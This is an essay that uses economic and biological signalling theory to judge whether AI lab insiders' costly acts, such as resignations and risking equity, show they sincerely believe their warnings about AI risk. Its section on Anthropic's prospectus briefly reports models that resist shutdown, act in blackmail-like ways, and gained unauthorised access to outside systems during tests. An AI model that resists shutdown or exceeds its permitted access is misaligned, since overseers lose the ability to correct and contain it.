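# Costly personal acts as evidence that AI lab insiders believe their own warnings

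## The question and the people it concerns

Some of the people who build the most capable AI systems say publicly that those systems could cause human extinction. In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind agreed that the danger should rank alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In July 2026 hundreds of AI employees signed an open letter calling for a slowdown, according to a syndicated essay that NDTV carried that September. Critics suspect that such warnings serve the people who give them. A few lab insiders (present or former employees, executives or founders of the companies that build the most capable models) have done things that lost them money or a career. Unlike talk alone, those acts allow a test of the critics' suspicion.

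Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote on X in September 2026: "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." Alex Turner, who resigned from Google DeepMind that summer, defended the researchers who quit. They "are saying there's smoke because there's smoke", he said in an interview for NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World*.

Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the labs their chips, has called their fears a "distraction", and President Trump has called them "a hoax", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors*. When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, David Hsu, who studies technology and entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, criticized the company for "asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety. He made the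 comment in an email to CBS News, quoted in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Hsu called this a governance problem and did not accuse anyone of lying. But the mismatch he described feeds the suspicion that insiders don't believe their own warnings, because one might think that people who really expected a catastrophe would not ask investors to fund the technology that could cause it.

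The marketing objection has three versions. The commercial version holds that warnings sell the product, because a machine that could end the world must be powerful and a firm that worries about it looks like a careful supplier. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, calls AI's enormous risk, combined with its potential, "in some ways" Anthropic's main selling point, and notes that the company courts business customers by stressing safety. The regulatory version holds that an established lab can afford to comply with rules that would put a smaller one out of business. Some in Silicon Valley see Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a "doomer" who wants to slow AI and "shut out the competition", according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei*. The third version attributes the warnings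 to vanity rather than money, since someone who claims to be building the most dangerous technology in history is also claiming to be one of the most important people in history.

These benefits are real, but a firm can profit from a fear that its founders really have. The objection also leaves out the warnings' downsides for the firm. Anthropic tells investors that a serious incident could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation, and that the returns on its safety spending are unclear. The commercial version of the objection also applies much better to an executive with a large shareholding than to a researcher who gives one up by leaving, though the researcher may still find the warnings flattering.

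### Belief, strength of belief, and truth

Arguments about these warnings tend to confuse whether a person believes the warning, how strongly they believe it, and whether it is true. A warning is sincere if the person giving it believes it, and accurate if it is true. Someone can sincerely give a warning that is false, or repeat a true one for publicity without believing it.

Strength of belief gets the least attention. Hubinger has put the chance that AI kills humans within the next ten years at more than 10 per cent, according to the Hindustan Times' *May resist shutdown, mimic blackmail, hide info*. Someone who accepts that figure still thinks he will most likely live to spend his savings. He can keep his shares and his job without contradicting himself, particularly if he thinks his work lowers the risk. Saying that AI "could" kill everyone requires a weaker belief still, since a person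 can say it sincerely while giving it one chance in a thousand. An act that makes sense only for someone close to certain of disaster would therefore show a stronger belief than one that makes sense at 10 per cent.

It can also be unclear what event a published probability refers to. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) presents Amodei's well-known range of 10 to 25 per cent as the probability that AI destroys humanity, whereas the essay in NDTV presents it as the chance of things going "really, really badly". A permanent worldwide dictatorship would fit the second description but not the first.

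People also disagree about whether the warnings are accurate, and those on both sides seem sincere. Todd's *why ai wont do what we want by default* reports that Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern machine learning, has argued that making AI follow instructions is an engineering challenge like any other. Working inside a lab does not settle the matter either. Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months as a researcher, told Roytburg (2026), in *I'm just stuck*, that he does not believe in recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI systems will soon improve themselves by doing AI research. Many warnings of a sudden loss of control rely on that idea, but Ho said models are poor at choosing experiments and at recognising which results matter. Turner dismissed a famous sceptic, Andrew Ng, by remarking that fame does not mean someone knows "what they're talking about here",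 and the remark applies equally to people who have made a sacrifice.

### Several fears under one name

"AI risk" covers several fears. One is extinction, usually through AI systems that escape human control. Another is misuse of AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Other fears concern military use, especially weapons that select targets without a human decision, and the concentration of power and wealth. A person may have all of these fears but act on only one.

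Turner, for example, spoke to NDTV about out-of-control superintelligence, but he resigned after Google signed a Pentagon deal that, in his account, lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. His resignation is much stronger evidence of how strongly he objects to those uses than of how likely he thinks extinction is.

The same difficulty arises with companies. Anthropic took an expensive position on military use when it refused to let the American armed forces use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then directed federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk.

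Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Shortly before the pledge, Amodei had warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*). The pledge fits that worry at least as well as it fits a fear of extinction.

### Why a company's own warnings settle little

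On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO). In it, the company warns that advanced AI systems could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and adds that this concern exists even "within our organization". It describes models that resist shutdown or behave in ways resembling blackmail. According to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), the prospectus also discloses that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to outside parties' real systems during cybersecurity tests.

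Press counts of the risk section differ slightly. CBS News and the Associated Press both count 93 of 335 pages (28 per cent), and NDTV counts 94. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* lists 88 risk factors over 93 pages but puts the whole filing at nearly 440 pages, probably because that total includes material after the main body. An earlier, confidential draft had about 80 pages of risks in a main body of 261, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. SpaceX, which owns a rival AI developer and listed in June, devoted about 38 of 277 pages to risks.

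The length of Anthropic's risk section is weak evidence of anyone's beliefs. Most of the pages concern ordinary troubles such as keeping staff, securing computing power and depending on a few large customers. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. According to Mills's figures, Anthropic's section is 69,800 words long and Meta's is 15,600, but Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, wrote 50,400.

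A better reason for caution is legal. A company that sells shares to the American public must disclose the risks to their value, and investors can sue if the prospectus omits a material fact. Specific warnings also help the company defend itself if investors later claim they were misled. Amodei had been quoting his estimate of 10 to 25 per cent for years, so omitting the subject would have been legally rash even if every other executive at Anthropic thought the number absurd. The company would therefore have filed the warning whether or not its executives believed it.

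The warning didn't visibly put buyers off either. Demand was several times the number of shares on offer, and Anthropic set the price at $83, above its earlier range of $70 to $78, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. Nobody can observe what price the shares would have fetched without the warning. Still, the warning looks close to cheap talk, meaning a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making, whether or not it is true. Weeks earlier, in *How do you price the end of the world?*, Semafor journalists had drafted a mock version for fun.

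A prospectus can also understate what its signatories think. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) complained that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and treats the control of AI systems mostly as a routine matter. He thought the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" to sound like a normal business. If he is right, the filing is a poor guide to the leadership's beliefs because it understates their concern, whereas the marketing objection is that such warnings overstate it.

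### How labs pay their staff

What an insider gives up by leaving depends on how the labs pay. Many roles at OpenAI have salaries starting above $200,000 a year, but shares usually matter more. Fore cites Wall Street Journal figures showing that OpenAI's stock awards averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across roughly 4,000 people. At Anthropic, staff costs were about $322,000 per employee in a single quarter of 2026, nearly two-thirds of it stock, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. That figure includes benefits and payroll taxes, but omits a large class of share awards that Anthropic would start to record as an expense only once it went public.

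The awards are mainly options and restricted stock units. An option is a right to buy a share later at a price set when the company grants it. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a share once the employee meets certain conditions. Employees earn both mostly by staying at the company, a process called vesting. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* explains that vesting for most of Anthropic's stock units takes four years of service and also required the company to go public. An employee who leaves generally keeps vested equity and loses the rest.

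Many grants start with a vesting cliff, a minimum time before any shares vest. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, received 14 million options in 2024 at an exercise price of $1.30. A quarter vested after one year and the rest vest monthly over the next three years, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If Rao had left the day before that first anniversary, he would have kept no options instead of 3.5 million, worth about $286 million at the listing price. Delaying a resignation by a few weeks can therefore greatly increase how much an employee keeps.

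The value of a sacrifice also depends on when it is measured. Anthropic granted options in June 2025 at an exercise price of $2.38 a share. A share was worth $17.66 at the end of that year and $83 at the listing in November 2026, so shares that someone gave up in mid-2025 were later worth about 35 times as much. The value that bears on sincerity is the one the person could expect when deciding.

Before a company goes public, its staff can usually turn their shares into cash only when it arranges a sale. This is often a tender offer, in which a buyer offers a fixed price for a limited number of shares. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reports that a 2025 buyback at Anthropic let people with at least two years' service sell up to a fifth of their shares, for no more than $2 million. A tender offer in April 2026 was much larger, about $4.66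 billion at $25.91 a share, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*.

A lock-up is a period after a listing when holders may not sell shares they already own. Anthropic's staff could sell 10 per cent on the first day and may sell another 35 per cent after the company's results for 2026. The founders must hold most of theirs for 365 days, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*. Such restrictions still apply to people who leave. Ho, the former OpenAI researcher, had about $700,000 in vested shares that he could not sell until OpenAI had listed and its lock-up had ended. He risked lowering the value of a large part of his own wealth when he said publicly that the labs were overvalued.

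Averages exaggerate what a typical employee has at stake, because early hires hold a disproportionate share of the equity. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* values Anthropic's outstanding options and stock units at nearly $44 million for each of its 5,300 employees, based on a price of $83 a share and without deducting the cost of exercising the options. The research firm Sacra estimated that roughly 2,800 current and former employees had at least $1 million in vested equity before tax, though Reuters could not verify the figure, according to VCCircle's *Anthropic’s record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. If the estimate is right, close to half the current staff had less than that, and probably more, since the 2,800 includes former employees.

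The company had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so at least four in five of its employees in September 2026 had worked there for less than two years. On a four-year vesting schedule, more than half of their first grant was still unvested, and they would lose that part if they left.

### The acts in question

A personal sacrifice is evidence of a belief to the extent that people without the belief would have been less willing to make it. Money isn't the only thing to count, because approval or a shared ideology may make up for part of the loss. Some insiders have given up company shares, as Jacob Coxon did at Anthropic, or knowingly risked them, as Daniel Kokotajlo did at OpenAI, which eventually let him keep his. Some have resigned in protest, publicly giving an objection to their employer's conduct as the reason. Some have left to found a rival lab in the name of safety, exchanging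 a stake in one AI company for a larger stake in another. Others have taken private precautions, arranging their savings or their lives around a catastrophe they say they expect.

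## When a costly act is evidence of belief

Economists and biologists have long studied how an observer can learn what only another party knows when that party might gain by misleading the observer. Their models help explain why insiders' statements about AI risk are such weak evidence of what they believe, and which acts can be stronger evidence.

### What words alone can convey

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled a sender who knows something a receiver does not. The sender sends a message, and the receiver then chooses an action that determines how well both do. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that models of such cheap talk also assume the receiver cannot verify the message.

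Sobel and Crawford found that such messages can still convey some information, because the sender divides the range of possible truths into bands and reports which band contains the real one. Under some further assumptions, the messages are more informative when the two parties' preferences are more alike. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the sender can reveal everything if both parties want the same thing, but the message is of no use to the receiver if one party's gain is always the other's loss.

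Suppose a lab insider has a private estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe, and listeners initially think every figure from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. Listeners want their level of concern to match the insider's estimate, but the insider wants their concern to be ten points higher, perhaps to get attention or because the public seems complacent. Each side's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the gap between the level of concern it wants and the level that results. The insider can't credibly report an exact figure, because listeners would expect it to be somewhat exaggerated and discount it.

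The insider can tell listeners only whether the risk is above or below 30 per cent. If the insider calls the risk "small", listeners assume the average of the lower band, 15 per cent. If the insider calls it "serious", they assume 65 per cent. An insider whose estimate is 30 per cent wants listeners to assume 40 per cent, which is halfway between 15 and 65, and so has no preference between the two words. Insiders with higher estimates prefer "serious", and those with lower estimates prefer "small". An insider who wanted to inflate concern by 25 points or more could convey nothing about the risk. Even insiders who believe their warnings can therefore be expected to use vague words such as "serious", as long as they want a little more alarm than their own estimates justify.

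Reputation can make talk more reliable. *How online misinformation works* (2025) lists lost influence and social standing among the things that deter lying, but only if the losses are large enough to offset what the liar gains. A weather forecaster who invents storms loses listeners within days, but an insider who exaggerates a danger ten years away risks little in the meantime. Even afterwards nobody could prove the exaggeration, because someone who really put the risk at 10 per cent would also have expected a decade without a catastrophe.

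### Spence's job market

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how an employer can tell able applicants from less able ones before hiring them. Any applicant can claim to be able, so the claim doesn't help the employer. But applicants can also get an education, which Spence assumed costs able people less, counting time and psychological strain as well as money.

In his example, a less able worker produces 1 unit for the employer and an able worker produces 2. An amount y of schooling costs the less able worker y and the able worker y/2, and it doesn't raise either worker's output. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a required amount of schooling, L, and 1 to everyone else, so nobody gains by acquiring any amount other than zero or L. Each worker therefore compares a wage of 1 without schooling to a wage of 2 minus the cost of L. The table shows this comparison for three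 values of L.

| Schooling required (L) | Less able worker's wage after cost | Able worker's wage after cost | Who gets the schooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | Both |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | Only the able worker |
| 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 | Neither |

If the employer requires schooling level L, less able workers skip it when 2 − L is less than 1, and able workers get it when 2 − L/2 is more than 1. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups, and the employer can infer ability from education. If the requirement is 0.8, everyone meets it, and the employer soon finds that many of the workers paid 2 produce only 1. If it is 2.5, even able workers skip the schooling, because they would net only 0.75.

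Spence also showed that a costly act can reveal nothing when everyone does it. Suppose half the workers are able, and the employer assumes that anyone with less than 0.4 units of schooling is not. It pays those people 1 and everyone else the average, 1.5. Both kinds of worker then get the schooling, because after the cost of schooling they end up with 1.1 and 1.3 rather than 1, and the employer still cannot tell them apart. Similarly, a pledge that every founder of a company makes, as all seven of Anthropic's did, cannot show which founders are more committed than the others.

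Education may bring status as well as a higher wage, and Spence noted that any such return should be added to the wage. When L is 1.5, only able workers get the schooling. If the schooling also brought everyone who had it status worth 0.6, a less able worker would end up with 1.1 instead of 0.5, and would get the schooling too. It would then no longer distinguish able workers from less able ones, even though it cost the same as before.

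A worker in this model need not intend to signal anything. People get the schooling because they gain from it, and the employer draws a conclusion from the fact that others wouldn't have gained. Similarly, an insider might resign only to stop doing work that seems dangerous, and observers could still learn from it.

### The handicap principle and its correction

Biologists faced the same problem with animals. Zahavi (1975) proposed in *Mate Selection* that features such as the peacock's tail are handicaps that test the quality of a mate. A peahen cannot inspect a male's genes, but a male that has survived with a burdensome tail has passed a test that a weaker one might have failed. Zahavi later generalized this into the principle that signals must be costly to be reliable. People reason in much the same way when they assume that a bigger sacrifice always proves a deeper conviction.

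The idea met early criticism, as Penn and Számadó recount in *The Handicap Principle* (2019). Richard Dawkins objected that if females favoured costs as such, evolution should produce males with one leg and one eye. Several mathematical models failed to make Zahavi's original proposal work. Opinion changed in 1990, when Grafen's *Biological signals as handicaps* described a model in which honest signalling was stable and concluded that Zahavi's major claims were "thus vindicated". Most biologists accepted this, and the handicap principle spread to anthropology and psychology.

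Penn and Számadó argue that Grafen misread his own result. His model assumes that a given display harms a weak male's chances of survival more than a strong male's. A weak male would lose more from the added danger of a larger tail than he would gain in matings, which keeps his display honest. The equations depend on that difference and do not require the display to harm strong males by any particular amount. Grafen found harm to strong males only because he had separately assumed that the weakest males suffer none. Penn and Számadó also point out that the model is nearly identical to Spence's, which biologists had not cited before Grafen.

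In *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) gave a general proof that the cost honest senders incur has no effect on whether honesty is stable. That cost can be zero, or even negative, which means that the signal benefits the sender whatever the receiver does. The cost a sender would incur by cheating is what deters cheating.

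Magnus Enquist's model of animals competing for food, which Penn and Számadó also discuss, shows how a signal can be honest without being costly. Each animal is weak or strong and can give either of two signals, neither of which costs anything. A weak animal that signaled that it was strong would scare off weak rivals but would sometimes have to fight a strong one. If the expected injuries outweigh the extra food, weak animals signal honestly.

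Senders can also differ in what they gain. Begging may take the same effort for a hungry chick and a well-fed one, but the hungry chick benefits more from the food, so begging may be worthwhile only for the hungry chick. This case is the closest to that of lab insiders, because a believer and a sceptic can lose the same shares by resigning, while only the believer feels relief at having left.

*A general signalling theory* (Számadó, Zachar and Penn, 2025) goes further and claims that such differences are both necessary and sufficient for honest signals where interests conflict. The critics want to drop the term "costly signalling". Other biologists keep it for the corrected theory, in which the cost of dishonesty keeps signals honest, so part of the remaining dispute is about labels. On either view, a large cost is neither necessary nor sufficient to make a signal honest.

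Real signals may also be only partly honest. In *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, Kane and Zollman (2015) ran computer simulations in which either partial honesty or handicaps could evolve, and found that partial honesty was far more likely to do so. Lab insiders are not evolving populations, but a mixture of honest and misleading signals is plausible among them too. Some people who don't believe the warnings will have other reasons to resign, so a costly act can make sincerity more likely without proving it.

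### The model applied to lab insiders

Let C be what an insider loses by acting, such as shares, salary and friendships at work. Let R be what anyone would gain by acting, believer or not, such as fame or a good job elsewhere. Let b be what only a believer gains, such as a clear conscience or the sense of having reduced the danger. A believer acts if b + R is greater than C, and a non-believer acts only if R is greater than C. The net cost of the act is C − R.

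Suppose that resigning costs an insider $2 million and earns $500,000 in speaking fees and job offers, and that a believer values a clear conscience at $3 million. The believer resigns and the non-believer stays. If the rewards rise to $2.5 million, both resign, and an observer learns nothing about what either one believes. If instead the cost rises to $4 million while the rewards stay at $500,000, neither resigns. Resigning distinguishes the believer from the non-believer only when the cost (C) is greater than the rewards (R) but less than the rewards plus the value the believer places on a clear conscience (R + b).

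This is why the amount a person gives up can mislead if it leaves out what they gain. Any ambitious sceptic would give up $20 million in shares for an executive position worth $25 million. But a junior researcher who gives up $100,000 and gets nothing back needs a reason other than money to leave, so the researcher's act is better evidence of belief, although the amount is 200 times smaller.

Under this model, resigning can be evidence of belief even when it isn't a sacrifice overall. In the first case above, the believer who resigns comes out $1.5 million ahead by their own reckoning, once the clear conscience is counted. In this sense, cynics are right that people who follow their conscience are only pleasing themselves. That doesn't weaken the evidence, because a person without the belief would not have needed to resign to have a clear conscience.

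C might depend on belief. Someone who expects a catastrophe may value shares less, since they may not live to spend the money. A 10 per cent chance of catastrophe reduces the value by about a tenth at most. The same person may also expect AI to become extraordinarily powerful, which would make the shares worth far more if humanity survives. Belief could therefore make leaving seem either cheaper or more expensive, and most of the difference between believers and non-believers has to come from b.

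People within each group also differ. Some non-believers care a great deal about fame, some have quarrelled with their manager, and some have little left to vest. For them R may exceed C, in which case they will act without the belief. The more common such people are, the weaker the act is as evidence of belief.

### A worked example with invented rates

The likelihood ratio is the probability that a sincere person would perform the act, divided by the probability that an insincere person would. By Bayes' theorem, multiplying the odds of sincerity before the act by this ratio gives the odds afterwards.

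Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 insiders warn that AI could kill everyone and 500 of them believe it. If 6 per cent of the believers give up their shares and resign, and 1 per cent of the rest do the same for other reasons, then 30 believers and 5 non-believers resign. The likelihood ratio is 6, and resigning in this way raises the probability that an insider is sincere from 50 per cent to 86 per cent (30 out of 35).

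Suppose that resigning brings fame. More people of both kinds then find it worthwhile, and the resignation rates rise to 8 per cent of the sincere and 4 per cent of the insincere. Forty sincere and 20 insincere people now resign, so the ratio falls to 2 and the probability that someone who resigns is sincere falls to 67 per cent. Each resignation is therefore weaker evidence of sincerity, even though more sincere people resign than before.

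The result also depends on the observer's opinion beforehand, as the next table shows.

| Probability of sincerity before the act | After an act with a ratio of 6 | After an act with a ratio of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 33% |
| 50% | 86% | 67% |
| 80% | 96% | 89% |

Two people can therefore agree on how strong a piece of evidence a resignation is and still disagree about whether the person who resigned was sincere. Someone who started out suspicious can reasonably remain unsure.

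Staying reveals very little in this example. At the original rates, 965 people stay, and 470 of them are sincere. That is 49 per cent, barely lower than before. If few believers make the sacrifice, not making it is poor evidence that someone is insincere. The resignations also reveal little about the people who stay. An observer convinced that a departing researcher was sincere has learned little about the chief executive, whose costs and rewards are different.

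In Spence's model, an employer eventually sees how productive each worker is and can correct mistaken beliefs about what education indicates. People watching the AI labs never get that feedback because they cannot check how many of those who resigned were sincere. They have to estimate the proportion from the circumstances of each act.

### Four checks for any case

Four questions help with that estimate: Did the person expect the loss when they acted? Did anyone later compensate them for it? Was the act public? Which belief would make the act sensible?

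Someone who left Anthropic in mid-2025 might have given up shares then worth $100,000. If they thought the shares had a one-in-ten chance of rising 35-fold, as they later did, and would otherwise stay flat, they expected to lose $440,000, far less than the $3.5 million the shares were later worth. If someone expected to keep their shares but lost them through a contract clause they hadn't read, the loss is not evidence of conviction.

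A refund weakens the evidence only if the person could foresee it. Daniel Kokotajlo kept the OpenAI shares he had risked, but this does not reduce the risk he thought he was taking. Someone with $2 million at stake who thought there was an even chance the company would relent would have expected to lose $1 million. Once a company has backed down in public, the next person to defy it has less to fear, so the same act is weaker evidence. Refunds can also come from elsewhere, such as a donor who supports people who leave, and this support belongs in R if the person knew of it in advance.

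An act that someone expects to stay private offers little prospect of fame, so the most persuasive case would be a sacrifice that the person tried to hide and someone else revealed. Observers rarely hear of such cases, and the acts they do hear about are disproportionately public. A public act doesn't prove vanity, because a person who wants to warn the world has to be heard. Publicity can also increase the sacrifice by putting off future employers. But it makes the motives hard to separate, a problem that the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole have modelled.

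Finally, what an act is evidence of depends on which belief would make it worthwhile. Spence observed that the same characteristic can be a signal for some jobs and not for others, because its cost may be related to one ability and not to another. Likewise, an act can be good evidence of one belief and poor evidence of another, as was the case with Alex Turner's resignation over military uses. Selling company shares makes sense for someone who expects a catastrophe, but also for someone who thinks the company is overvalued. Economists once offered followers of a doomsday prophecy a choice between a little money now and much more after the predicted date. Few acts isolate a single belief as well as choosing the smaller sum in that situation.

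The decision to resign also depends on what a researcher thinks resigning will achieve. If she thinks safety work inside a lab is the best way to reduce the danger, b is negative, because leaving would feel like desertion. Two equally frightened colleagues can therefore make opposite choices if they disagree about where they would be useful.

### Why an act shows only that belief passed a threshold

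The benefit b depends partly on how likely the person thinks the danger is. As a simplification, let b = pV, where p is that probability and V is the value the person would put on having acted if the danger were certain. The person then acts if p is greater than (C − R)/V. An act that passes the four checks shows that p was above this threshold, but not how far above.

If the net cost is $1 million, a person whose V is $20 million acts at any probability above 5 per cent. A person who cares less about conscience or future generations, and whose V is $4 million, acts only above 25 per cent. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent would be enough for the first person to act. If it were only slightly more than 10 per cent, it would not be enough for the second, even if both sincerely believed it.

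Wealth changes the threshold too, because losing a given sum hurts a rich person less. Economists often assume people care about proportional changes in their wealth. On that assumption, losing $1 million of $2 million hurts about 34 times as much as losing $1 million of $50 million. If two such people valued the act equally, and the poorer one would act only above a probability of 35 per cent, the richer one would act above about 1 per cent. So an early employee who is already rich and gives up $1 million shows much less about the strength of their belief than a recent hire who gives up half of everything they own.

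To infer a belief from an act, an observer must guess at the person's wealth and values, and both guesses may be badly wrong. Suppose someone says there is a 50 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone, and then makes a sacrifice that would be worthwhile for them at 5 per cent. The sacrifice supports the claim that they take the danger seriously, but it is little evidence that they believe the chance is as high as 50 per cent.

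According to *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024), an act can prove that the actor expects its benefits to outweigh its costs. A costly act still leaves open whether the danger is real, because someone who is certain but mistaken will give up as much as someone who is right. If insiders have better information than outsiders, learning that they are sincere gives outsiders some reason to take the warning more seriously. How much reason depends on the quality of that information, which the size of the sacrifice does not measure.

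Sacrifices would reveal more if people could choose their size, since those with stronger beliefs could make larger ones. Spence showed that when the options are too limited, schooling can fail to separate able workers from less able ones, even though it costs the able less. If workers can get only 1 unit of schooling or 3, then 3 units cost even the able worker more than the higher wage is worth. One unit costs the less able worker no more than it gains them, so it deters nobody. Many insiders face a similar choice. Someone moderately worried about extinction may find resigning too large a sacrifice, while signing an open letter is too small a sacrifice to distinguish them from a colleague who isn't worried at all.

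## Giving up company shares

Journalists use the phrase "gave up equity" for two different acts. Some people have refused to sign terms that their vested shares depended on, and so risked losing pay for work they had already done. Others have left before their shares vested, losing mostly pay for work they no longer had to do.

Suppose an engineer holds $2 million of vested shares, and another $2 million will vest if she stays two more years. If she moves to a rival that pays equally well, she loses the unvested shares but earns as much over the same two years. If her old employer cancels her vested shares, she is $2 million poorer, because she can't redo the past work for someone else. Risking vested shares is usually better evidence of conviction, since people give up unvested shares for any of the ordinary reasons they change jobs, while risking vested ones takes a less ordinary motive.

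Daniel Kokotajlo risked vested shares when he left OpenAI in April 2024. Jacob Coxon gave up unvested shares when he left Anthropic in September 2026, but kept vested shares in OpenAI, his previous employer.

### OpenAI's exit agreement

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them for life from criticising the company. Even admitting that the agreement existed breached it. Anyone who declined to sign, or signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity. Vox revealed this in an article that the software developer Simon Willison quotes.

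The equity consisted of profit participation units, which give the holder a claim on the company's profits. Getahun reports in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* that a typical package was a base salary of $300,000 and about $500,000 a year in these units. OpenAI could therefore threaten to cancel more than 60 per cent of such an employee's annual pay after the employee had earned it.

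Few employees could have foreseen a lifelong ban on criticism. Their employment contracts reportedly required them to sign a "general release" on leaving or forfeit their units, but that term ordinarily means only a promise not to sue. Chambord Benton-Hayes, an employment lawyer in California, called the threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual", according to Business Insider. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* recounts two cases, reviewed by Vox, in which the company's exit documents expired after only seven days.

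### Kokotajlo's refusal

In a June 2024 statement on X, Kokotajlo wrote that OpenAI had clearly threatened, in its paperwork and messages, to take away his vested equity in 60 days if he refused to sign. After much thought, he and his wife decided that being able to speak out later mattered more to them than the shares. He told OpenAI that he could not sign because he considered the policy unethical. The company accepted his decision, and he left.

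That spring, another user of an internet forum had asked him how much he had passed up. He replied that the equity was hard to value but was probably at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. When asked, he confirmed that this meant the family now had $15 for every $85 he had given up.

By refusing, he kept the right to criticise OpenAI using information that was not secret. He was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined.

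Kokotajlo seems unlikely to have been seeking fame. In the same forum discussion, before Vox's article turned the agreement into a scandal, he wrote that he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say about OpenAI and that he was "a bit scared of media attention". Someone who wanted attention might still have written that, but he had not announced the 85 per cent figure to the press and gave it only when someone asked. Other users discussed raising money to compensate him, but only after he had refused.

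### Whether he kept the shares

The day after Vox published its article, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman confirmed that the clause existed. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". He also said he hadn't known about the clause and should have. A second Vox article cast doubt on his claim that he hadn't known. According to Business Insider, Altman had signed incorporation documents in April 2023 for the holding company that handles OpenAI's equity, and Vox found language in them that gave the company very broad discretion.

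Later in May, OpenAI wrote to its former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not the employees had signed. It also said it would stop enforcing the bans on criticism, except where the company and the employee had promised not to disparage each other, according to NBC Los Angeles.

Kokotajlo therefore kept his equity. OpenAI had threatened to act after 60 days, and if that period began when he left in April, the company backed down before it ended.

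Some later accounts overstate what Kokotajlo gave up. The blurb for The Diary Of CEO's *OpenAI Whistleblower FINALLY Speaks* (2026), a podcast interview with him, claims that he "walked away from $2 million", but OpenAI never took the shares. In a podcast transcript from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the host more accurately describes him as "risking giving up millions of dollars".

### The loss he expected

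Kokotajlo lost nothing in the end, so the strength of the evidence depends on what he expected to lose when he refused to sign. He seems to have thought the money was gone, since he wrote on the forum of "the equity I gave up" before OpenAI changed its policy. OpenAI now says that it had never cancelled anyone's vested units, but a departing employee in April 2024 had no way to know that. Those who had signed could not discuss the agreement, and the paperwork suggested that OpenAI did cancel units.

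Kokotajlo may still have seen some chance of keeping the shares. OpenAI might have been reluctant to carry out such an unusual threat, or a court might have stopped it. One forum user thought the agreement was unenforceable, based on press reports and general principles of contract law, though he had not seen the contracts or studied Californian law. But OpenAI could also have let Kokotajlo keep his units and quietly excluded him from the sales in which employees turn them into cash.

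The next table shows how bad the gamble was at different chances of losing the shares, again assuming that people care about proportional changes in their wealth. The last column gives the certain loss that would be equally bad.

| Chance of losing the shares | Average loss, as a share of family wealth | Equally unwelcome certain loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.5% | 17% |
| 25% | 21% | 38% |
| 50% | 43% | 61% |
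| 90% | 77% | 82% |

Even if Kokotajlo thought there was a 90% chance that OpenAI would relent, refusing was as bad as a certain loss of a sixth of his family's wealth. If he thought OpenAI would probably carry out its threat, refusing was worse than losing half. The table leaves out future earnings, which would make the loss easier to bear for a researcher whom other AI companies would pay well. However, Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI, instead of joining another AI company.

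The dollar figure is less certain than the proportion. If the shares were worth the $2 million given in the podcast's blurb and made up 85 per cent of the family's wealth, the family would have had about $350,000 left.

Someone who thought OpenAI was basically harmless would have had little apparent reason to take this risk, since refusing gained him only the right to criticise the company. He was unsure what he would say, but keeping that right still made sense if he thought there was a fair chance that he would someday need to speak about something important.

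But he could have wanted the freedom to speak about something other than extinction. Someone who strongly objected to gagging former employees could have refused on principle, and Kokotajlo did tell OpenAI that the policy was unethical. Someone who expected OpenAI to mislead the public about more ordinary harms might also have refused. The link to catastrophe comes from his stated reason for leaving. He said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly in building systems generally smarter than humans. The refusal makes that explanation more believable, because he was willing to risk most of his savings to remain free to repeat it.

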